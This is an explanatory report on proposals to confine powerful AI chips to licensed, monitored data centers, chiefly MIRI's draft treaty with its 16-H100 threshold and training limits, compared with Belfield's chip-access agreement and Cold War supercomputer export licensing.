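# Confining High-End Computing to Licensed Data Centers: Proposals, Precedents and Consequences

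## What confining computing to licensed data centers would mean

Confinement is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computers that run it. The most powerful chips could be kept only in data centers (industrial buildings full of networked computers) that a public authority licenses and monitors. Everyone else would use the chips remotely or not at all. A license would let a data center's operator hold controlled chips on conditions such as inspection, record-keeping or checks on customers. The proposal is part of a wider field called compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. Most of the rules that governments have made in this field are milder, and many apply to foreigners rather than residents.

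### Chips, clusters and models

The proposals concern AI chips, processors built for the large matrix calculations that create and run AI models. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual yardstick. Developers join thousands of these chips into a cluster, networked closely enough to work on one task. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) illustrates this kind of networking. The rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of processing cores working in parallel in one location over a high-speed link. It excludes computers connected over long distances only by the internet.

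Training means making a model from data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which set out the standard case for regulating computing, describes a 2023 American executive order that required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 chip at top speed would need about 1,600 years for a run of that size. In principle, 20,000 of them could finish in a month, though real chips do not hold their top speed for long.

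Inference means running a finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. But serving millions of users takes so many copies that most AI computing goes to inference. Amazon's cloud division said inference made up 90 percent of its own workload.

Training a model produces a file of numbers called its weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. A rule about chips can only limit the computing power people have for running the model, because it cannot recall a file that has already been published.

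### Four things a rule can restrict

A government that wants to limit powerful computing can regulate who owns chips, who operates a facility, who rents capacity or which workloads are run. Ownership rules would resemble the bans many countries have on keeping explosives at home. Facility rules would resemble those for restaurants, which need a permit and must admit health inspectors, whoever owns the ovens. Rental rules would be like a car-rental clerk checking a customer's driver's license, and workload rules like letting a print shop copy almost anything except banknotes.

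Rules on facilities, rentals and workloads already exist for AI, or did for a while:

- **Facilities.** The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes an American rule of January 2025 that gave a general authorization for shipping advanced chips to pre-approved data centers abroad. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.
- **Rentals.** The 2023 executive order obliged cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, to identify their foreign customers. It lapsed with the order's revocation in January 2025, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips.
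- **Workloads.** The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Confinement combines a ban on private ownership with a licensing requirement for facilities. Unlike an outright prohibition, it keeps renting legal. A biologist or a start-up could still use a thousand H100s, but only on someone else's premises and under the terms of the license.

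Those terms would very likely cover renting and workloads too. The data center operator controls the chips' network connection and can cut users off, so it is the obvious party to make responsible for checking customers and monitoring jobs. A rule that covered only ownership would also let people rent computing they weren't allowed to own. During the consultation on the BIS rule, a commenter pointed out that Chinese users who could not get supercomputers at home could send their work to machines in other countries, and BIS replied that it shared this concern.

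*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the basic tools for monitoring customers' computing as ready for use. Cloud companies' records already show which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much power, and software that reads such signals has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. That result holds for customers who are not hiding anything. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their jobs, and a customer can split work among several providers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses a different check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor cannot tell what the chip is working on.

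### Converting thresholds into chips

Any rule about "powerful" chips needs a number. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits that store each value. Shorter values let a chip work faster but cause more calculation errors. Multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length puts arithmetic of different precision on one scale.

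Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without it the values are half as large, as the University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page notes, and the export measure takes the lower rate:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip's 16-bit rate is half its 8-bit rate, so the 16-bit calculation gives the same total. One H100 is therefore about 15,800 TPP, and dividing a threshold by that number gives its equivalent in H100s. The January 2026 US rule on sales to China, as summarized by JD Supra, allows case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, or 1.3 H100s. Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, license applicants add up the TPP of each chip, so 1,000 H100s count as 15.8 million TPP. The treaty proposal in the next section sets its threshold at 16 H100s, or roughly 253,000 TPP.

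TPP is a crude measure of performance because it leaves out memory. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, but has more and better memory and outperforms it at inference. Researchers who count the world's chips mostly use another unit, the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's 8-bit rate by that of the H100, so one of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3. The two measures can diverge. Nvidia's newer B300 performs three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8, but its count in H100-equivalents stays the same because it depends only on the 8-bit rate.

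### Why computing attracts regulators

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain, and that no other ingredient of AI scores highly on all four.

Large AI data centers are easier to detect because of their size and the power they use. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Even so, an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another plant, and a satellite picture of the building does not show whether the machines inside are doing AI work. Small clusters are much harder to detect. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so two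 such servers use about as much power as a few home car chargers. A rule covering clusters that small would have to rely on sales records and inspections.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that people can be denied access to it, because chips are physical. One user's computation takes up capacity that nobody else can use at the same time, and whoever holds the chips can shut them off. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Computing power can also be quantified. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, while nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

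The supply chain is the most striking of the four. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds those machines. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each of the controlled goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three.

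Chip design has become less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's custom chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Fabrication is the tighter bottleneck, and China has not yet overcome it. The Institute for Progress expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of American production. Ansari nonetheless thinks the window for controls is narrowing. Controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and by then the industry may no longer be concentrated enough to make them practical. Monitoring new chips as they leave the factory also does nothing about chips already sold.

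### What supporters hope for and opponents fear

Supporters want assurance that nobody is conducting dangerous training runs, especially in secret. Belfield imagines regulators approving the largest runs in advance, much as they approve rocket launches, with access to the newest chips as the reward for compliance. The misuses governments worry about most include cyberweapons and biological weapons. Supporters would control hardware before a model exists instead of policing its use afterwards because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, a finished model runs on comparatively few chips, it can be stolen, and copies are very hard to find. But neither work goes as far as confinement. Belfield would put conditions on massive concentrations of chips, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation. Anyone who wants to confine small clusters must also argue that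 they are themselves dangerous or that large projects could be hidden among them.

Opponents argue that confinement would do serious harm for an uncertain benefit. Sastry and colleagues collect several objections, including that licenses centralize power, protect established companies from competition and encourage industry to capture its regulator. Monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets, and a government record of who holds which chips would be valuable to spies. A technical objection may be the hardest to answer. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, and some dangerous specialized models need little of it to begin with. To keep up, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which under confinement would mean covering more and more ordinary machines. Belfield concedes that the case for his own proposals would be much weaker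 if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### Who holds the chips now

Most AI chips already sit in the data centers of a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the newest available figures, from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's capacity.

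The best-known AI developers already do most of their computing in other companies' data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies, though Anthropic planned large purchases of its own for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that those two and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation and 20 million sold.

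Chinese companies, specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave, and everyone else hold the remaining 29 percent of capacity. Epoch AI does not separate out governments, universities or individuals. Some universities, including Tübingen, own H100s, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points to publicly funded pools such as the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC. Individuals account for very little of the total, partly because it includes data-center chips but not the graphics cards in home computers. Confinement would therefore leave most of the world's capacity where it is, under a new license. A large share of owners would probably have to give up or move their machines, though they hold only a small share of the chips.

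None of the American, European or British measures described so far stops a resident from buying an AI chip. The 2023 executive order came nearest, but it only required anyone with a very large cluster, equal to about 50,000 H100s, to report it. Sastry and colleagues' review of government action in early 2024 lists public investment, subsidized access, export controls and reporting duties, but no ban on ownership. China went further in 2025, when its regulators banned imports of two Nvidia models, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. This industrial policy limits what residents can buy from abroad but leaves them free to own Huawei's chips.

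## The proposed treaty that would move every large chip cluster into monitored sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has written the most detailed plan for confinement. Its technical governance team published the plan in November 2025 as a draft treaty with commentary. The plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The team believes companies are on course to build such a system before anyone knows how to make it safe, and wants a halt that could last for decades. It would enforce the halt mainly by controlling chips.

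The treaty would bind a country's own residents as well as foreigners. A laboratory with 100 H100s, whether in Boston or Beijing, would have to move them to a monitored site, but it could keep legal ownership and use the chips remotely. The largest data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned if they accepted monitoring. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

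### Governing bodies and changes between drafts

An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have set up an international agency under a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Most decisions would have needed only a majority. In Scher and colleagues' version, the top body is an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree before the council can act, and either can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections, keeps the records and proposes technical standards.

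The change makes surprise inspections harder to order. A country that suspects another of hiding chips can ask for a "challenge inspection", and once the council approves, the accused country has 24 hours to open the site. A majority could approve an inspection under the book's draft, but the later text would let the United States and China each block inspections on their own soil. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely on their own intelligence services. Members would have to promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

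The numbers have changed much less. The 16-chip threshold and the training limits are the same in the book's draft, the paper and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal again that July, under the same title, in conference proceedings. A revised text of the paper lowers the H100's rated speed from 990 to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which reduces the cluster limit from 253,440 to 253,184 TPP. That makes no practical difference, but a new limit on memory does. Chips now count as a large cluster if they exceed either the processing power of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100, so fewer than 16 H200s would exceed the limit. The memory limit should make it harder to split a forbidden training run among many small clusters.

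The Technical Body's director-general may change the cluster size or the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower threshold for cluster size.

### What each training limit triggers

The chip rules exist to enforce limits on training. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit.

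| Size of training run | Treatment | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Ban | More than 73 days |

A developer planning a run in the monitored band would have to report its code, its data and the expected FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The developer could use only training methods on an official whitelist. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The book's draft was more lenient, since a run counted as approved if the agency neither ruled on it nor gave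 notice that it needed more time within 30 days.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties and a hundredth of the level at which the 2023 American order required a report. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model from scratch. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models, many of which are open-weight, but the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from substantially improving them. The Technical Body could let training runs exceed the ceiling for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

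### How the authors arrived at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues wanted a line low enough that someone with unmonitored chips could not practically reach the ceiling. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and chips that average half their top speed:

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Dividing each limit by that rate gives the time needed:

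10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

A single H100 would need 32 years to reach the ceiling, while a data center with 100,000 of them could reach it in under three hours. Both times would double with 16-bit arithmetic.

So the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could pass the lower limit in a week without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far looked harmless. They describe reaching the ceiling on such hardware as "somewhat impractical", which seems fair for a run that would tie up half a million dollars' worth of chips for two years. But the limit on improving older models would be easier to break. Anyone with 16 H100s at home or in an office could download a powerful model for free and reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in about ten weeks.

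### What owners and governments would have to do

Article V, the heart of the confinement plan, covers any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they pass any one of three tests:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than internet service outside data centers.
- They work together on a job, however slow the connection.

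Two servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 chips and stay outside the rule. A third server in the same building brings all three under it. On a literal reading, ownership doesn't matter, so three tenants with one server each would form a covered cluster even if their machines weren't connected. The rule also covers every supercomputer.

Each government would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find these clusters and move them into facilities declared to the Technical Body. By the same deadline, it would have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network links, and then update it at least every 90 days. The sites would have to be accessible to inspectors, for example within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. They would also have to be few enough to monitor, and the Technical Body could order further consolidation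 if they were not.

Small owners would do most of the physical moving. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it is and install cameras, seals and other security equipment, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move to a shared site. For clusters in between, the outcome would depend largely on whether inspectors could secure the building. The treaty would also ban splitting up a cluster to escape the rule, so a university with 24 H100s could not avoid it by sending eight of them to another campus.

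Later moves, even within one country, would need 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and inspectors could watch. Emergency moves could go ahead with notice as soon as practicable. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission. A lab could no longer mail a faulty processor back to its supplier without an international body's approval.

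The timetable for small clusters looks unrealistic, even by Scher and colleagues' own estimates. In their appendix, authorities monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They then have about two years to find clusters of 16 to 100. But Article V requires all these clusters to be in declared facilities after 120 days, so many governments would probably be violating the treaty from the fifth month, even if they weren't trying to cheat.

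### Tracking new chips and watching old ones

Once the existing clusters were in declared sites, governments would have to stop new ones from forming elsewhere. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow chips from the manufacture of processors and their high-speed memory through packaging, testing and assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between member countries would normally be approved and sales to non-members refused. The Executive Council could also cap annual production to keep any country from stockpiling chips before quitting the treaty.

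The draft is unclear about whether small buyers could get new chips. Article VI calls for monitoring every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster, which, taken literally, leaves no way to buy one for an office. But Article V allows unmonitored sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents and calls only for reasonable efforts by governments to monitor sales. The commentary suggests watching sales above one H100-equivalent and deliberately does not propose registering every chip. Scher and colleagues therefore seem to expect small private purchases to continue. A final treaty would have to settle the point, because under the literal reading of Article VI, small owners could keep their existing chips but not replace them when they wore out.

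Inside the declared sites, Article VII would allow continuous monitoring by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Operators could be required to declare what their chips were doing, and the Technical Body could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. The Technical Body could also slow the connections between chips. Training requires far more communication between chips than inference does, so a data center with slow connections could serve existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

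The list of methods includes remote deactivation, a mechanism in the chip that would let the Executive Council disable it when nobody could verify compliance. Engineers would first have to develop a secure version and fit it to existing chips. Because the council needs consensus, neither the United States nor China could disable the other's chips without its consent. Scher and colleagues discuss a stronger arrangement in which each country could permanently shut off the other's clusters, but leave it out of the draft.

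Continuous inspection of private businesses has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site. But those inspectors mostly examine physical processes, while an inspector in a data center might be exposed to a hospital's patient records or a company's unreleased product. Scher and colleagues would limit what inspectors could see and use more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities. They admit that unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair.

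Monitoring could also become more intrusive than the draft provides for. Scher and colleagues focus on training because, as of August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They write that governments would also have to control inference if a model could do much of AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading labs, so governments writing a treaty today might need to monitor what people ask finished models to do.

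### The case for moving the chips

Scher and colleagues reject a rule that would require owners to report their chips but let them keep the machines where they are, mainly because they think inspectors need physical access to verify how today's chips are used. Software that reports a chip's location would not be enough, since an owner could decline the update. Secure remote monitoring might eventually make it unnecessary to move the chips, but they expect it to take another two to five years to develop. For now, they see consolidation as the only workable alternative to destroying the chips.

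The other arguments for moving the chips are about distrust between countries. Each side will suspect the other of hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would reassure nobody. Tracking only new chips would leave existing ones unmonitored, and even if those became a small share of the world's total, there could still be enough of them for a dangerous training run. Concentrating chips in a few known places would also make it possible for other countries to disable them if the host country broke the treaty. The draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, so a small company that complied could be moving its machines from an office that no foreign military would target to a site that might be attacked.

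The argument is strongest for big clusters. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in just over a day, and moving or securing it would clearly reduce the danger. Twenty H100s would take about 19 months, so confining clusters of that size makes sense mainly as a precaution against someone combining many of them, or against a breakthrough that makes small clusters far more powerful.

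### Universities and small companies

Scher and colleagues say the rule would have little effect on hobbyists because very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This is very likely true. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal roughly 50 to 160 home computers.

But individuals are the easiest group to exempt. According to MIRI's summary, 16 H100s is also about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. One such lab would be right at the threshold, and a department with two labs' servers in the same machine room would be well over it. The appendix lists start-ups and research organizations among the likely owners of smaller clusters, and for them half a million dollars can be an ordinary investment in equipment.

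The treaty's 16-H100 threshold would apply to more buyers as chips improved. Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100s on Epoch AI's scale, so seven of them would exceed the threshold. If the price of computing kept falling, a 16-H100 cluster would eventually cost much less than $500,000. The treaty would slow this trend by restricting research on more efficient AI chips, which is itself a considerable drawback.

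Scher and colleagues also argue that moving small clusters is "not an overly onerous restriction", because owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers do. This is reasonable for many companies. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and a start-up that runs a customer-service model may not care where the hardware is.

The comparison with cloud computing is imperfect. A cloud customer can usually switch providers or buy its own machines. Under the treaty, every site would have the same inspectors and the same list of approved training methods, and officials could slow the chips or shut them off. Remote access would also work poorly for researchers who experiment with the hardware itself and for hospitals whose patient data may not leave the premises. Under the draft, governments should avoid housing AI chips alongside other computers, which would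 complicate matters for universities with general-purpose supercomputers. Scher and colleagues concede that this separation is not strictly necessary and might cause more trouble than it saves.

The claim about individuals is therefore correct but leaves out the owners who would bear most of the burden. The claim about remote use holds for routine work but is much weaker for research.

### Can governments find the small clusters?

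Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

For the smallest clusters, the treaty would rely on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. Sales records and whistleblowers would help somewhat. These measures would probably work with law-abiding universities and companies, which buy from established dealers and have little reason to risk prosecution. They would work less well with the people it is most important to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 5,800 clusters of 17 chips.

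Their best reply is that governments do not need to find every small cluster to secure most of the world's chips. In their model of cluster sizes, a few sites hold most of the capacity, so authorities register most chips long before they register most clusters. Epoch AI's ownership figures support this. But the reply also weakens the case for a threshold as low as 16, because the last few percent of chips would account for most of the searches and nearly all of the forced moves. The owners with the strongest reasons to hide would also be the hardest to catch.

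### Is the line too low?

Sixteen H100s have far less computing power than the hardware behind the best models. At the speed assumed above, they would need 200 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of 64 chips would exempt more universities and start-ups, and a run of that size would still take 50 years. Models trained at that scale have not caused a catastrophe, so a critic can reasonably ask why 17 chips should be a concern.

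Scher and colleagues propose a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 64 H100s could reach in six months. They set it well below the computing used for the largest existing models because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous and algorithms keep improving. They estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, which is also why they want to restrict research on algorithms.

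The limit on chips depends on the compute ceiling. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP supports a limit of about 16 chips, while a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow 160 by the same two-year test. The choice of 16 is rough. The book's draft notes that it is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe, but says 16 is likely still safe for some time.

### Countries that stay outside

One objection to the treaty is that if only cautious countries joined, they could leave AI development to reckless ones. MIRI argues in a separate reply that outsiders would soon run short of chips. Their existing chips would break or become obsolete, and a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every important step in making new ones. Outsiders also could not use the coalition's data centers for forbidden training, because inspectors would be monitoring those centers.

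Members would get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions, bans on their AI services and, in the extreme case, sabotage or attack. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

How well the treaty would work depends mostly on China. If China joined, a country outside the treaty would struggle to build a modern chip industry from nothing, but if China stayed out, the coalition would face a rival with its own chip factories, many capable researchers and a large stock of hardware. MIRI also acknowledges that researchers might move to countries outside the treaty, and that their progress on algorithms could, over many years, cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, because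 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure of this kind with superintelligence could kill everyone.

### Belfield's alternative: control which countries get chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use the same manufacturing bottlenecks for a less restrictive purpose. Countries could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international agency judged their regulation of frontier AI adequate. Belfield models this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards.

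The agreement would develop in four phases. Governments would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then make each holder responsible for passing chips on legally, with random audits to catch diversion. In the third phase, new chips would have built-in security features. In the last phase, members would withhold advanced chips from countries that refused to take part.

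Belfield's proposal would treat a university with 24 H100s very differently from MIRI's plan. It would leave small-scale computing mostly alone, and the university could keep its machines as long as its country followed the rules. Large companies would face more scrutiny but could keep training frontier models under supervision, which MIRI's treaty would forbid.

Belfield's plan needs fewer countries to start, because the main suppliers are the United States and a handful of its allies. It would also give outsiders reasons to smuggle chips, build their own factories or find methods that need less computing. Belfield expects complaints that the agreement unfairly divides the world into countries that are allowed advanced chips and countries that are not. The plan could reassure governments about training in other countries, but unlike MIRI's, it would not assure them that nobody at home was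 assembling an unmonitored cluster of 17 chips.

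## Supercomputer export licensing from the Cold War to 2006

Western governments restricted sales of powerful computers to foreign buyers for decades before anyone proposed confining AI chips. These controls are the closest precedent for a data-center license, because the United States allowed some supercomputers to be exported only if the buyer guarded the machine, screened its users and opened its records to inspectors. They offer no precedent for banning private ownership at home, since an American university or company could own any computer it could afford.

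### Lists, speeds and country tiers

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris that kept a common list of goods to restrict in trade with communist countries. Any member could block another's sale. Supercomputers became a concern in the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research began selling them (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). Officials worried that the machines would help other countries design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes. An agreement with Japan, the other main manufacturer, extended the controls to non-communist buyers from 1984.

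Johnston judges that this system worked until the mid- to late 1980s. Early supercomputers were huge, manufacturers built very few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years after the purchase. A government could therefore hardly acquire one in secret, let alone run it.

Licensing officers measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an estimate of its top speed. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license for exports above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the level to 1,500, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, rated a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at 408 MTOPS, about twice the level that had defined a supercomputer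 in 1992.

CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has no veto, and each member decides on its own exports. In January 1996 the United States sorted the world into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
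| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For nearly every computer, and officials normally refused |

The split in tier 3 left exporters to work out whether a customer was civilian, and they made serious mistakes. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the ministry had bought several supercomputers from Silicon Graphics without an export license. Press reports put them at about 4,500 MTOPS, which could be sold without a license to a civilian buyer but not to a military one. The company said Russian officials had described the work as environmental science. But the customer was the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 under its formal name, and Johnston notes that the laboratory's website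 mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. IBM computers reached another Russian weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

Congress responded in November 1997 with a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had 10 days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a license. American officials also had to check on every such machine after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the president had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months, a period Congress later cut to 60 days.

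### A computer under guard

For the most sensitive sales, a license came with a security plan that the buyer had to sign. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, lists more than 30 conditions from which officials could choose. They included:

- **Access.** The computer had to stand in one secure building under round-the-clock supervision. Security staff issued the passwords and could refuse anyone whose work did not fit the license. Nationals of tier 4 countries could not use the machine, even indirectly.
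- **Programs.** Users could write and test software freely once staff had verified its purpose. Before a program could run at full scale, security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify it. They could also stop a job and inspect its output.
- **Records.** Staff had to check usage logs daily and keep them for at least a year. An independent consultant, paid by the buyer, audited the logs every quarter.
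- **Connections.** The buyer needed permission from Washington to link the computer to an outside network, and officials generally did not allow remote terminals.
- **Inspections.** American officials or the exporter could visit at short notice at least once a year and read users' files.

At universities, a committee with members from each department also had to review every request for computing time and report monthly on any job that exceeded its limits.

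MIRI's treaty would impose many of the same controls, including approval before a run and the power to pause it. The big difference is that the 1996 rules treated remote access as a danger and usually forbade it, whereas confining high-end computing to licensed data centers depends on it.

India's purchase of a Cray supercomputer shows what such conditions meant in practice. India wanted at least two supercomputers to predict the monsoon. Negotiators were deadlocked for a year before they reached a tentative deal on safeguards in December 1986, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In October 1987 Washington approved a $20 million sale of a single-processor model, the XMP-14, instead of the two-processor XMP-24 that India had requested, according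 to the Los Angeles Times in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that India's Cray supercomputer went to a forecasting center in New Delhi and stayed under direct American security until 1994. India could not use it for space or nuclear research. Indian newspapers complained that "American highhandedness" had kept the country's aeronautical engineers off the computer. Cray officials cited those complaints as evidence that the safeguards worked, according to a press article reposted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). The conditions did keep people with potentially military projects away, but they also kept engineers in a poor country from using a machine their government had paid for.

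The Indian case was unusually strict. By 1998 the government was checking exported computers much less. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and that monitoring the safeguards was ultimately the exporter's job. Embassy staff had made 20 checks on exported computers in three years, and special teams from Washington had made 19 visits in 1997. The checks established only that the computer was still there. Energy Department laboratory officials said that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing and that the visiting officials had no computer training. China allowed no visits until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections.

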